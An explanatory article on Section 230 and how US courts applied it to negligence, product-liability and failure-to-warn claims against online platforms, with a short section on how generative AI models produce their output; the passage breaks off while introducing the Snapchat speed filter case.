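# Section 230, negligence claims against internet platforms, and generative AI

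## What Section 230 says and why Congress passed it

Section 230 is a provision of US federal law that limits the liability of online services for material that other people post on them. Congress enacted it in February 1996 as part of the Telecommunications Act. Its central sentence bars courts from treating a website, app or internet provider as the publisher of information that came from someone else. For almost thirty years, judges have relied on that sentence to dismiss defamation suits against platforms, and many suits for negligence and defective products, often before either side has gathered evidence. Since about 2021, they have let more such suits go forward. In the same years, companies began to sell AI systems that write text and make pictures on request. These systems raise the question of whether their output is information that someone else provided, which Congress had no reason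 to consider in 1996.

### The tort law behind the statute

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person, the plaintiff, can sue for money. Most American tort law is state law, and much of it is common law, which judges develop case by case.

Negligence, the broadest tort, requires the plaintiff to prove four elements: duty, breach, causation and harm. The defendant must have owed the plaintiff a legal duty of reasonable care and breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would have taken in the same position. The breach must have caused the harm, meaning that the harm would not have happened without it and was of a foreseeable kind. The plaintiff must have suffered actual harm, and courts compensate a broken leg much more readily than lost profits or distress alone. In suits against online services, much of the argument concerns duty. The plaintiff has to say what a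 careful service would have done, and if the answer is to take the post down, the claim starts to look like one against a publisher.

Product liability law covers those who make or sell defective products. A manufacturing defect is an error in how a particular unit was made. A design defect exists when the unit was made as intended but the design itself is unreasonably dangerous. Many states require the plaintiff in a design defect case to show that a safer design was feasible at reasonable cost, while some look instead to what an ordinary consumer would expect. A maker can also be liable for failing to warn users of a danger it knew or should have known about. Design and warning claims overlap heavily with negligence claims, and plaintiffs usually plead them together.

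Section 230 arose from defamation law. Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation, and libel is its written form. The common law sorts defendants by their role in spreading the statement. A newspaper that prints a defamatory letter is a publisher, and it is liable as if it had written the letter. A bookshop, library or newsstand is a distributor, liable only if it knew or had reason to know of the defamatory content. A telephone company is a mere conduit that carries calls without choosing or hearing them, and it is ordinarily not liable for what callers say. Liability is stricter for defendants with more control over what they spread. An editor reads the letter before it runs, a bookseller could not read every book in the shop, and nobody expects the phone company to listen to calls.

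The online services of the early 1990s did not fit this scheme well. They carried thousands of messages that no employee had read in advance, but could delete any of them afterwards.

### CompuServe and Prodigy

CompuServe, one of the two leading online services of the time, offered subscribers more than 150 special-interest forums. An outside firm managed the journalism forum, which carried *Rumorville USA*, a daily newsletter written by another firm. The makers of a rival product sued CompuServe for libel, alleging that in April 1990 *Rumorville* had called their product a "new start-up scam" and suggested that they had gained access to its stories through a back door. Judge Leisure (1991), in *Cubby v. CompuServe Inc*, ruled for CompuServe without a trial. The firm that wrote the newsletter loaded each issue directly into CompuServe's computers, and subscribers could read it immediately,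 so CompuServe had no chance to review it first. Leisure likened the service to a library and held that it could be liable only if it "knew or had reason to know" of the statements, and the plaintiffs had no specific facts to show that it did. He relied on *Smith v. California*, a 1959 Supreme Court decision about a bookseller who had an obscene book in stock. The Court had reasoned that if booksellers were held responsible for the contents of every book they stocked, they would sell only the books they had inspected, and the public would lose access to the rest.

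Prodigy, the other leading service, had at least two million subscribers and presented itself as a family-oriented network. In October 1994 an unidentified user of its "Money Talk" bulletin board accused Stratton Oakmont, a Long Island brokerage, of criminal fraud over a stock offering. The firm sued for libel. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, Justice Ain (1995) held that Prodigy was a publisher because it issued content guidelines, used software to screen every post for offensive language, and engaged "Board Leaders" who could delete messages. Prodigy objected that nobody could manually review the 60,000 messages users posted each day. Ain accepted that bulletin boards should generally be treated much like bookstores and libraries, but he found that Prodigy's "conscious choice, to gain the benefits of editorial control" exposed it to greater liability.

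The ruling did not order Prodigy to pay anything. The MediaLawLetter (1995) reported that a trial still had to settle whether the statements were false and whether Prodigy had taken enough care. The trial never took place because Stratton Oakmont dropped its $200 million suit in late October 1995, in a settlement that included an expression of regret from Prodigy, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (1995). The accusation had some basis, since the firm's founder, Jordan Belfort, was later convicted of securities fraud.

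The two cases left the service that moderated worse off than the one that didn't. CompuServe had read nothing and could not be held liable until someone notified it of a defamatory message. Prodigy had deleted some insults, which made it liable for every defamatory message on its boards, including those it had never seen. In *Section 230*, Cox (2022), one of the law's two sponsors, describes the result as a perverse incentive to run a service where "anything goes".

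Both decisions came from trial courts and did not bind other courts. Cox writes as though New York law had freed unmoderated platforms from liability altogether, but Leisure left them liable once they knew or had reason to know. That rule has a milder version of the same problem, since a service learns more if it reads its users' posts. Ain had considered the worry about incentives and rejected it. He reasoned that if customers wanted a family-oriented service, the market would pay Prodigy for the extra risk. Congress stepped in within nine months, so his prediction was barely tested.

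### The Cox-Wyden amendment

Congress's main concern about the internet in 1995 was pornography. Senator James Exon of Nebraska had proposed a Communications Decency Act that would make it a crime to put "indecent" material online where minors could see it, and on June 14 the Senate adopted it by 84 votes to 16. Representatives Christopher Cox, a California Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, wrote an alternative, the *Internet Freedom and Family Empowerment Act*. It relied on parents and online services to filter material, and it protected services that did so.

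Cox told the House on August 4 that the amendment would protect "computer Good Samaritans" from the kind of liability that Prodigy had faced in New York (Congressional Record, 1995). He said it would also make it national policy that the federal government would not regulate content on the internet, a statement also quoted in *Section 230*, a report for Congress (Brannon and Holmes, 2024). The House approved the amendment by 420 to 4. Senators who had just voted for Exon's text did not want to be seen abandoning it, so the negotiators for the two chambers kept both. Section 230 therefore carries the name of the Communications Decency Act, even though its sponsors wrote it to defeat that act. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the indecency provisions in *Reno v. ACLU*, but Section 230 remained in force.

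A sponsor's recollections 26 years later are weak evidence of what Congress meant, but the record from the time agrees with them on the main point. The conference report, the negotiators' joint explanation of the final bill, lists overruling *Stratton Oakmont* as one of the section's specific purposes. The policy statements in subsection (b) are broader. They include removing disincentives to filtering technology and preserving a free market online "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". A law meant only to reverse the ruling against Prodigy could have protected just the services that moderate, but the aim of keeping the internet free of regulation is a reason to protect services that don't moderate too. Much of the later disagreement about Section 230 is over which aim should guide the reading of its text.

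### The text

Section 230 is titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code. Its operative sentence, subsection (c)(1), bars courts from treating a "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". Courts commonly call this protection "immunity", though the sentence does not use that word. The sentence also does not require the service to moderate, act in good faith or respond to complaints.

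The statute defines an "interactive computer service" as essentially anything that "provides or enables computer access by multiple users to a computer server". Courts have read this broadly. Brannon and Holmes list decisions that apply it to Google, Facebook, Amazon and Craigslist, to broadband companies and web hosts, and to libraries and employers that let people use their computers. The definition also includes any "access software provider", a category relevant to the later discussion of AI.

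Subsection (f)(3) defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" that reaches people through an interactive computer service. Because partial responsibility is enough, two parties can both be providers of the same post, and a service that helped to develop the post cannot say that it came from "another" provider. A company can also be an interactive computer service for its users' reviews and an information content provider for the articles its own staff write. Its status in a lawsuit depends on its relation to the particular material at issue. Congress defined neither "creation" nor "development", so the courts had to decide how much a service can add to someone else's material before it becomes an information content provider itself.

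Subsection (c)(2) covers the removal of material. Under (c)(2)(A), a service is not liable for voluntary, good-faith action to restrict material that it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. Under (c)(2)(B), services, including makers of filtering software, are not liable for giving others the technical means to restrict such material. Courts often apply (c)(1) to removals too, rather than limiting it to posts that a service leaves up. A defendant has reason to prefer (c)(1) because it involves no inquiry into good faith.

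Under subsection (e)(3), Section 230 overrides conflicting state law, which lawyers call preemption. States may enforce laws that are consistent with Section 230, but nobody may bring a claim "under any State or local law that is inconsistent with this section". The clause matters for tort claims because negligence, product liability and defamation are nearly all state law. A negligence claim that would treat a service as the publisher of someone else's words therefore fails, however strong the evidence of carelessness. Without the clause, a state court might have treated the federal policy as one consideration among several.

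### The exceptions

Subsection (e) also lists the kinds of law that Section 230 does not affect. The first is federal criminal law, so a platform cannot use Section 230 as a defense to a federal prosecution. In 2018, for example, the Justice Department obtained guilty pleas in a money-laundering case from corporate entities behind Backpage.com, a classified-advertising site. Most courts apply this exception only to prosecutions, so it usually does not help a private plaintiff who sues over conduct that is also a federal crime. The exception does not cover state criminal law.

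The second exception is for intellectual property law, so Section 230 does not block copyright or trademark suits. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the exception covers state intellectual property law, such as the right of publicity, which lets people sue over commercial use of their name or face. In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, limited the exception to federal law, reasoning that a patchwork of state rules would defeat the statute's purpose. In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), the Third Circuit, which includes Pennsylvania, held that the exception also covers state law. The Third Circuit's reading fits the text better, since the exception refers to "any law pertaining to intellectual property" and other parts of the section distinguish state from federal law.

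The third exception preserves the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, the federal law on wiretapping and interception, along with similar state laws. Congress added the last exception, for sex trafficking, in April 2018. It allows certain state prosecutions, as well as civil suits under the federal trafficking statute when the underlying conduct amounts to the federal crime of sex trafficking. This is the only substantial change Congress has made to the section, apart from a duty, added in 1998, to tell customers about parental controls. PolicyRisk's *Protection for Private Blocking and Screening of Offensive Material*, an unofficial copy of the section dated September 23, 2026, shows no amendment after 2018.

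None of these exceptions mentions negligence or defective products. Someone who brings an ordinary injury claim against a platform therefore has to show that subsection (c)(1) does not apply to the claim.

### The three-part test

Courts apply a three-part test to decide whether (c)(1) bars a claim. The defendant must be a provider or user of an interactive computer service, the claim must treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of information, and that information must come from another information content provider. According to Brannon and Holmes, (c)(1) does not bar the claim if any of the three is missing. Defendants usually raise (c)(1) in a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case at the start because the plaintiff would have no right to relief even if the facts alleged in the complaint were true.

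Suppose a user of a town's online forum falsely writes that a local dentist reuses needles. Patients leave, and the dentist sues the company that runs the forum for defamation. The forum is an interactive computer service because many people reach its server through their own computers. Defamation is liability for publishing a false statement, so the claim treats the company as a publisher. The user wrote the post and the company added nothing to it, so the information came from someone else. All three conditions are met, and the judge dismisses the case. The dentist can still sue the user if the user can be identified.

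Small changes to the facts show what each part does. If the company's moderators had deleted a dozen rude posts that morning and missed this one, the judge would still dismiss the case. Congress set out to overturn the rule in *Stratton Oakmont*, under which those deletions could have made the company a publisher of the post. If an employee had written the headline "Local dentist reuses needles" above the post, the company would be the provider of the headline and could be liable for it, but not for the post. If the dentist were instead suing the company over an unpaid dental bill, the claim would have nothing to do with publishing, and the answer to the second question would be no.

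The case is harder if the dentist writes to the company, explains that the post is false, and gets no reply. At common law, such notice could make a distributor liable. Subsection (c)(1) uses the word "publisher", and *Zeran v. America Online*, the 1997 appeal that shaped later negligence claims, addressed whether that word includes distributors.

A service can lose this defense and still win the case. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) points out that a service without the protection is liable only if some other law prohibits what it did and the plaintiff can prove a claim under that law. The dentist would still have to prove falsity and fault, and a negligence plaintiff would still have to prove duty, breach, causation and harm.

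### How a generative model produces its output

It is easy to say who wrote what in the forum example, but harder with a generative model because of how these systems work.

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or sound after training on many examples. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use large language models, which handle text as tokens, meaning words or pieces of words. To train one, a developer gathers an enormous body of text, much of it written by strangers on the web, and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters, which number in the billions or more, to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. The finished model consists of those parameters. It has no library of the original documents to consult, although it can sometimes reproduce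 passages from them, especially ones that appeared many times.

A model at this stage will continue any text in any direction. The developer then trains it further on sample conversations and on ratings of its answers by people or other models. This later training strongly affects the model's tone, what it refuses to do, and how it responds to someone who mentions suicide or asks for medical advice.

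When a user types a request, called a prompt, the system usually combines it with instructions that the user does not see, written by the developer or another business. From this text the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. If the text so far is "The dentist was accused of", the model might give "malpractice" a probability of 30 percent, "fraud" 20 percent, and thousands of other tokens the remainder. The program picks one at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling, then adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. If it picks "fraud", the following tokens will tend to fit a story about fraud, perhaps with a date and the name of a court, even if no such case exists and no one has ever written that sentence. Because the choice is random, the same prompt can produce a different answer the next time.

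Many image generators instead start from random visual noise and remove it in steps, guided by the prompt, until a picture is left. They learn to do this from huge sets of captioned images. Some chatbots also search the web before they answer and add the pages they find to the prompt. Part of an answer may then quote or paraphrase a page that an identifiable person wrote, while the model composes the rest.

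## How the statute came to bar negligence claims

Subsection (c)(1) does not mention negligence, and Congress wrote it to undo a ruling about libel. An appeals court extended it to negligence claims in a single case, less than two years after the law took effect. Like the dentist in the forum example, the plaintiff had found a false post, told the service about it, and waited.

### *Zeran v. America Online*

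On April 25, 1995, six days after the bombing of the federal building in Oklahoma City, someone advertised "Naughty Oklahoma T-Shirts" on a bulletin board of America Online (AOL), a subscription internet service with millions of members. The post advertised shirts with tasteless slogans about the bombing and told buyers to call "Ken" at a Seattle number. The number belonged to Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with it. Zeran could not change the number because he ran a business from home. He phoned AOL the same day, and an employee promised to take the post down but said that AOL did not post retractions. More advertisements appeared over the next few days, and by April 30 Zeran was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He received death threats after an Oklahoma City radio announcer read out the first post on May 1 and urged listeners to call the number.

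In April 1996 Zeran sued AOL for negligence, claiming that it had taken too long to remove the posts, refused to print a retraction and failed to screen for repeats. He never sued the author, whom he could not identify. The posts appeared before Section 230 took effect, but Zeran filed afterward, and the courts applied the statute. The trial judge ruled for AOL on the written pleadings alone, taking the facts Zeran alleged as true.

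On appeal, Zeran argued that AOL was a distributor that knew of the libel because he had reported it, and that Congress had protected services from treatment as a "publisher" without mentioning distributors. In *Zeran v. America Online, Incorporated*, Chief Judge Wilkinson (1997) rejected this argument for a unanimous panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia.

Wilkinson reasoned that a defamation plaintiff must show that the defendant published the statement, and that the common law treats everyone who helps to spread a libel as a publisher, down to the newsstand. On this view, distributor liability is a "subset" of publisher liability, and the rule that a distributor must know of the libel concerns only fault. Failing to remove another person's libel can also count as publishing it. Wilkinson added that notice pushes a service further into the publisher's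 role, because it must then decide whether to keep, edit or withdraw the post. Zeran called his claim negligence, but the wrong he described was that AOL had left a defamatory message where people could read it.

The opinion also has a practical argument, which later courts have quoted at least as often. If notice created liability, a service would have to investigate each complaint, judge the post's legality and decide on the spot whether to risk a lawsuit. It could be liable for leaving a post up but not for taking it down, so the safe course would be to delete whatever anyone complained about, true or false. Anyone who disliked a post could force this decision by complaining, at no cost. Services would also have a reason to stop screening, since screening would show them more posts they could be accused of ignoring.

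Wilkinson had no evidence on how services would behave, because the case never got past the pleadings. But the imbalance he described is real. A forum loses only one post by deleting an accurate complaint about a surgeon, but it may have to pay for a trial if it keeps the complaint up. Congress accepted some of that risk for copyright in 1998. Under that law, a service that hosts infringing material generally loses its protection unless it removes the material promptly after a proper notice. So a notice system is workable, at least with statutory rules about what a notice must contain and how the user can answer it, but Zeran was asking for liability without such rules.

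Wilkinson described the immunity more broadly than Zeran's case required. He wrote that the section bars "any cause of action" that would make a service liable for information from a third-party user. Zeran pleaded negligence, but his complaint was close to a libel suit and easy to treat as one. The panel did not have to consider a negligence suit over an assault, which is different in substance from libel.

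### From reputation to personal injury

The Florida Supreme Court took that step four years later. In 1994 Richard Lee Russell lured an eleven-year-old boy and two other minors into sexual acts, filmed them, and used AOL's chat rooms to market the pictures and sell a videotape. The boy's mother sued AOL for negligence. She alleged that AOL had received complaints about Russell and had reserved the right to close any member's account without notice, but had neither warned nor suspended him. She did not allege that images of her son had been sent over AOL.

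The court held by four votes to three that Section 230 barred the suit. Chief Justice Wells (2001), in *Doe v. America Online, Inc*, quoted long passages from the two *Zeran* rulings and added little to them. He reasoned that the mother's case rested on AOL's negligent failure to control what its users posted, and that publishing advertisements for child pornography was analogous to publishing a libel. The analogy holds for AOL's conduct, since in both cases it carried a message and did not remove it, but is weaker for the harm. A libel does its damage through the readers who believe it, while this boy's injury began with a crime that Russell committed offline. Justice Lewis wrote in dissent that the majority had turned services into potential "silent partners in criminal enterprises for profit". A Supreme Court justice later made much the same argument about the statute's text, as discussed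 below.

Rosenn (2003), in *Green v. America Online*, extended the rule to harmful computer code. John Green, who represented himself, was in a chat room when another member sent him a "punter", a small program that froze his computer. He said he lost five hours' work and about $400. Other messages insulted him, and someone with a nearly identical screen name impersonated him. Green reported the punter's sender, faxed AOL a log of the chat, and claimed that AOL had negligently failed to police its service. The Third Circuit held that Section 230 barred his claims over both the program and the messages, because decisions about "monitoring, screening, and deletion" belong to a publisher's role. Green argued that the punter was not "information", since nobody could read it and it conveyed nothing. The court disagreed because dictionary definitions of "information" include signals.

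Green and the Florida mother did not dispute that they wanted AOL to act against particular users for what those users had sent. The family in *Doe v. MySpace Inc* (Clement, 2008) tried to bring a claim that did not depend on content at all. MySpace, then a leading social network, required members to be at least fourteen and hid the profiles of fourteen- and fifteen-year-olds from strangers. A girl whom the court called Julie Doe joined at thirteen by giving her age as eighteen, which made her profile public. A nineteen-year-old man contacted her through the site when she was fourteen, and the two later talked by phone. They met in May 2006, and he sexually assaulted her. Julie and her mother sued MySpace for negligence, arguing that it should have used age-verification software. They claimed that Julie and the man should never have been able to meet, and their lawyer repeatedly told the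 trial judge that they had no complaint about anything the pair had written to each other.

The trial judge called this "artful pleading". He reasoned that if MySpace had not published the communications, including the contact details, the assault would not have happened. The Fifth Circuit agreed that the claim was another way of suing MySpace for publishing them. It did not decide whether Texas law imposed any duty on MySpace, so the family might have lost even without Section 230.

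The court's reasoning covers too many cases because it infers the nature of the duty from the cause of the injury. Almost every harm that one user of a social network does to another involves a message at some point. If that is enough to treat the service as a publisher, almost every claim over such a harm will satisfy the second part of the three-part test. An age check would also have taken place when Julie signed up, before there was any message to review. The better argument for the result is that a rule about who may talk to whom is a rule about what the site publishes, but the court did not develop it.

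Matthew Herrick's case came closest to an ordinary product-liability suit. His former boyfriend set up fake profiles of him on Grindr, a dating app that matches users by interests and location, and directed other users to his home and workplace. Herrick said over 1,000 strangers came to his door, according to Socially Aware's *Appeals Court Again Upholds Section 230 Protections in Case Against Grindr*. Eric Goldman, a law professor and prominent defender of the statute, writes in *Important Section 230 Ruling from the Second Circuit* that Herrick said he had contacted the company dozens of times. Herrick alleged that the app was defective because it lacked features to stop impersonation.

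In *Herrick v. Grindr LLC* (2019), the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of the design, warning and negligence claims under Section 230. The court reasoned that the missing safety features mattered only because they would have made it harder for Herrick's ex-boyfriend to post fake profiles, or easier for Grindr to delete them. It therefore treated the design claim as a claim that Grindr had failed to block or remove a third party's content. It considered the app's matching and location tools neutral assistance, equally available to honest and dishonest users.

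The warning claim also failed for a reason unrelated to the statute. Herrick had deactivated his account in 2015, over a year before the harassment began, so a warning when he joined in 2011 would not have prevented it. His fraud and false-advertising claims also failed on their merits. The ruling was a summary order, which does not bind later panels, but it showed how broadly the defense could apply. The case ended when the U.S. Supreme Court denied review in *Herrick v. Grindr LLC* (2019).

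### The duty question

None of these courts had a general method for deciding when a negligence claim treats a service as a publisher. The Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California and most of the large platforms' home districts, provided one in a case much like Herrick's. In late 2004 Cecilia Barnes broke up with her boyfriend, who then posted profiles of her on Yahoo with nude photographs and her work telephone number. Men she didn't know began to call and visit her office. She mailed Yahoo a signed statement and a copy of her photo ID, then wrote again, but heard nothing for months. When a local news program was about to cover the story, Yahoo's director of communications phoned Barnes and said she would personally take the statements to the department that would deal with them. Barnes sued about two months later.

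Barnes claimed negligent undertaking, a form of negligence that applies to someone who takes on a task to protect another person and then performs it carelessly. She conceded that Yahoo might have had no duty to help her at first. O'Scannlain (2009) wrote in *Barnes v. Yahoo!, Inc.* that the name of the claim does not matter. A court must ask whether the duty the defendant allegedly violated "derives from the defendant's status or conduct as a 'publisher or speaker.'" Yahoo had undertaken to remove profiles, and removing material is something publishers do, so Section 230 barred the claim. The panel let Barnes pursue a separate claim that Yahoo had broken a promise.

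The duty question explains why the statute allows many negligence claims even when the harm occurs over the internet. In the Illinois Appellate Court's *Lansing v. Southwest Airlines Co.* (2012), a man sued an airline because one of its employees had used its computers and phones to threaten him. The court let the suit proceed because the man accused the airline of failing to supervise its employee properly, and employers have a duty to do so whether the employee makes threats by email or in person.

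O'Scannlain's question leaves much room to argue about how to describe a duty. Julie Doe's lawyers could have said that MySpace owed her the duty a summer camp owes children, to keep adult strangers away from them. Described that way, the duty has no obvious connection to publishing. The Ninth Circuit addressed this in *Calise v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024) by splitting the inquiry in two. A court first asks where the duty comes from. If it comes from an agreement, or from obligations the company has in a capacity other than publisher, Section 230 may not apply. The court then asks what the duty would require the company to do. If the company could meet it only by monitoring third-party content, the statute still bars the claim.

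The plaintiffs in *Calise* were Facebook users who said fraudulent advertisers had deceived them. Their negligence claim failed because it would have required Meta, Facebook's owner, to vet other people's advertisements. Their contract claims over the same advertisements survived because Meta's duty came from its own promise to moderate. The case was back before the Ninth Circuit in August 2026, when the consumer law group NCLC supported one of those contract claims in its *Brief of Amici Curiae in Calise v. Meta* (2026).

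Goldman (2024), in *Ninth Circuit Does More Damage to Section 230*, accuses the *Calise* panel of judicial activism and of reopening decades of settled law. That seems overstated for negligence, since the negligence claim failed. But the panel's question about what a duty requires could matter in a case like Julie Doe's, because checking a new member's age does not involve reading or removing anyone's posts. The Ninth Circuit also still uses the older three-part formula, which it quoted from *Barnes* in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), a suit over Facebook's role in violence in Myanmar.

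### One injury pleaded in two ways

Suppose an online marketplace for used bicycles also runs a warehouse that packs and ships them. A seller falsely lists a bicycle as "brakes serviced last month". The brakes fail on a hill, and the buyer breaks her leg.

In one version of her suit, the buyer says that a careful marketplace would have noticed earlier complaints about this seller and taken the listing down. A judge would almost certainly dismiss this claim, because any such duty would arise from displaying listings, and the company would have to read listings and remove some to meet it.

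In another version, the buyer says that a warehouse worker disconnected the brake cable to fit the bicycle into a box and did not reattach it properly. Anyone who packs bicycles for a living has a duty to do it carefully, whether or not they run a website, and the company could meet that duty by training the worker, without changing any listings. So Section 230 gives the company no defense, though the buyer still has to prove that the loose cable caused the crash.

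If she argues instead that the company should have verified sellers' identities before letting them list anything, the result is hard to predict. She is asking the company to check people rather than their words, but the courts in *MySpace* and *Herrick* treated similar demands as demands to screen content. A court that followed *Calise* would have to ask whether verifying identities requires the company to monitor listings, which is not obviously the case.

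### The textual case against *Zeran* and the replies

Courts adopted *Zeran* widely. According to Internet Library of Law and Court Decisions' *Usenet*, a California appeal court rejected it in 2003 in a case about a user who had reposted someone else's statements, but the state's supreme court reversed that decision in 2006. Florida's courts still follow *Zeran*, as a one-paragraph ruling by a Florida District Court of Appeal (2024) illustrates. The best-known attack came from Justice Clarence Thomas in October 2020, when the US Supreme Court declined to hear *Malwarebytes v. Enigma Software*, a dispute about filtering software. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Thomas Writes in Favor of a Narrow Reading* reproduces his statement, which agreed with the refusal but called for the Court to consider, in an appropriate case, whether the text matches the immunity that platforms enjoy.

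Thomas's main argument was one that Zeran had made and lost. Lawyers in 1996 distinguished publishers from distributors, as *Stratton Oakmont* had just done, but Congress used only the word "publisher". Lewis had supported this argument in his Florida dissent by citing the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the common law. One section covers a person who "only delivers or transmits" defamatory matter "published by a third person", which describes the distributor as someone other than the publisher.

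The *Restatement* does not settle the matter, though. Another section makes people liable for "continued publication" if they knowingly fail to remove a libel from their property, and the leading treatise of the time called distributors "secondary publishers". O'Scannlain found a 1952 California case in which the court let a jury decide whether a bar owner was responsible for republishing an insult about a woman because he had been slow to clean it off a bathroom wall. Congress could have had either usage in mind, but *Stratton Oakmont*, the ruling it was responding to, supports the narrower one.

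Lewis and Thomas both pointed to a difference in wording within the section. Subsection (c)(2) provides that no service shall be "held liable" for removing objectionable material in good faith, while (c)(1) provides only that no service shall be "treated as" a publisher or speaker. Congress could have used "held liable" in (c)(1) too if it had wanted a general immunity there. This is a good argument against reading (c)(1) as a bar on all liability connected with users' posts, and O'Scannlain accepted that much in *Barnes*. It does not resolve whether "publisher" includes a distributor.

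Thomas also argued that if (c)(1) protects a service's decisions to remove posts, the good-faith condition in (c)(2) becomes nearly pointless. O'Scannlain had offered an answer eleven years earlier. A service that helped to create a post cannot use (c)(1), but it can still use (c)(2) when it takes the post down. So (c)(2) still has a separate use, though perhaps a narrower one than its length and detail would suggest.

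Thomas also relied on the rest of the Communications Decency Act, which made it a crime to knowingly display certain sexual material to minors, even if someone else had created it. He thought it odd for Congress to abolish distributor liability by implication in the same act that expressly imposed it. But Section 230 leaves federal criminal law untouched, so Congress could consistently have wanted prosecutors to pursue knowing distributors of obscenity while protecting services from private suits under the laws of fifty states.

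The two sides also read the history differently. FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL*, an early critique of the decision, points out that Congress was responding to publisher liability as imposed in *Stratton Oakmont*, where the court expressly distinguished publishers from distributors. Lewis added that Congress had said nothing about overruling *Cubby*, under which CompuServe would have been liable for libels it knew about. Defenders answer that distributor liability still penalizes services that read their users' posts, and that Congress meant to remove the penalty on moderation. This is the most persuasive argument from Congress's purpose, but it is stronger against liability for what a service had reason to know than against liability after a specific, accurate complaint. In *Barnes*, O'Scannlain declined to choose between the two readings of "publisher", because (c)(1) does not mention defamation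 and applies to publishing in the ordinary sense of reviewing, editing and withdrawing material. If he is right, a plaintiff could win the argument about distributors and still lose a negligence case.

Later legislation supports the defenders. In 2002 Congress passed a separate law to create a child-friendly web domain and extended the protections of subsection (c) to the companies that would run it. In its report on that bill, the House committee approved of how courts had interpreted the subsection and cited *Doe v. America Online* as an example of a negligence claim the subsection was meant to stop. In 2018, after two decades of rulings that followed *Zeran*, Congress amended the statute to address sex trafficking but left (c)(1) unchanged. A committee's opinion in 2002 is weak evidence of what a different Congress meant in 1996, and legislators leave statutes alone for many reasons. Still,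 Congress knew by 2018 how courts were applying the law and responded with a narrow exception.

Some of the criticism of Thomas concerned procedure. TechFreedom's *Justice Thomas Garbles Section 230 in Unwarranted Judicial Commentary* objects that *Malwarebytes* was a narrow case about a little-noticed provision on filtering tools. Goldman, in *Justice Thomas Writes a Misguided Anti-Section 230 Statement*, notes that Thomas wrote without briefs on the questions he discussed. The Texas Supreme Court had such briefs in 2021, in a suit against Facebook by victims of sex trafficking. It found Thomas's reading plausible but followed the prevailing one. It ordered the negligence and product-liability claims dismissed but let claims under a state trafficking statute proceed.

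Thomas returned to the subject in July 2024, in a dissent that Justice Neil Gorsuch joined, when the Court refused to hear *Doe v. Snap*. A teacher had used Snapchat, a messaging app, to groom a fifteen-year-old student. The student sued Snap for negligent design, claiming that the app made it easy for minors to lie about their age and that its disappearing messages helped adults prey on them. The lower courts had dismissed the suit under *MySpace*. Thomas complained that platforms describe users' posts as their own protected expression when they challenge regulation, then disclaim responsibility for the same posts when someone sues over an injury. The two positions are less contradictory than he suggests, because a company can have both a constitutional right to select material and a statutory defense against liability for it.

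Justia's *Justice Clarence Thomas Details the Potential Dangers of Granting Sweeping Immunity* quotes Thomas's 2020 conclusion that a narrower reading of Section 230 would not necessarily make platforms liable and would just let plaintiffs "raise their claims in the first place". Which plaintiffs would benefit would depend on which of his arguments a court accepted. If distributor liability survived, the most important question would be whether the company had been notified. Zeran, Green, Herrick and Barnes had all complained to the companies they sued, and the mother in the Florida case alleged that others had complained. Julie Doe's family did not claim that anyone had warned MySpace about the man who assaulted her, so liability for knowing distributors would have helped them little. They would have needed Thomas's other argument, that a claim about how a company built its product concerns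 the company's own conduct and not its role as a publisher.

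## Claims about design, warnings and promises

The Ninth Circuit accepted a version of that argument in May 2016, four years before Thomas made it. Since then, plaintiffs have overcome Section 230 defenses with claims about missing warnings, unsafe designs, broken promises and defective goods. Each kind of claim rests on a duty that the company would owe even if it published nothing. Courts disagree about how broadly to apply this reasoning.

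### Failure to warn

Model Mayhem was a networking site for the modeling industry, with over 600,000 members. Two men browsed its profiles, posed as talent scouts, and invited women to auditions in south Florida, where they drugged and raped them and filmed the assaults for sale. Internet Brands, which had bought the site in 2008, allegedly knew by August 2010 that the men faced criminal charges and that they had found their victims through the site. That month it sued the site's original developers for not disclosing the risk of lawsuits, but it did not warn its members. In February 2011 one of the men contacted an aspiring model, whom the court called Jane Doe, and she became another victim. She sued Internet Brands for negligent failure to warn, and the company denied nearly all of her allegations.

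*Doe v. Internet Brands, Inc.* (Clifton, 2016) held that Section 230 did not bar a woman's claim that a website's owner negligently failed to warn her about two men who used the site to find victims. According to the complaint, the men had posted nothing on the site, and the company had learned about them from an outside source, not by reading members' posts. The company could have met the alleged duty to warn with a notice or an email, without changing anyone's profile. Sending a warning is a kind of publishing, but the company would have written the warning itself, and subsection (c)(1) covers only information from another provider.

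On its own, that last step would allow too many claims. The dentist in the forum example could say that the company should have put the note "We have been told this is false" beside the post. The note would be in the company's own words, but the dentist would still be complaining about how the company handled a user's post. Internet Brands knew that two men were committing crimes, not that a post was harmful, and that knowledge is the better limit on the ruling.

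California requires a person to warn a potential victim about someone else only if the person has a "special relationship" with one of them. Clifton left open whether a website has such a relationship with its members, so Doe had won only the right to argue that it does. Goldman (2016), in *Section 230 Baffles 9th Circuit (Again)*, predicted that every plaintiff would now find some failure to warn, and that litigation costs would rise. The Ninth Circuit soon applied the ruling to revive a suit against the dating site Match.com, which had allegedly received complaints about a dangerous man and done nothing, according to Fenwick's *9th Circ Limits CDA Immunity From Failure to Warn Cases*.

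### Design: the speed filter and random matching

On May 28, 2017, three young men aged 17 to 20 were driving in Walworth County, Wisconsin. Their car reached 123 miles per hour, ran off the road at about 113 and hit a tree, killing all three. Minutes earlier, a passenger, Landen Brown, had opened Snapchat's Speed Filter, which put the user's current speed on a photo or video. Snapchat also awarded trophies without telling users how to earn them, and many users suspected that a picture taken at 100 miles per hour would earn a reward.

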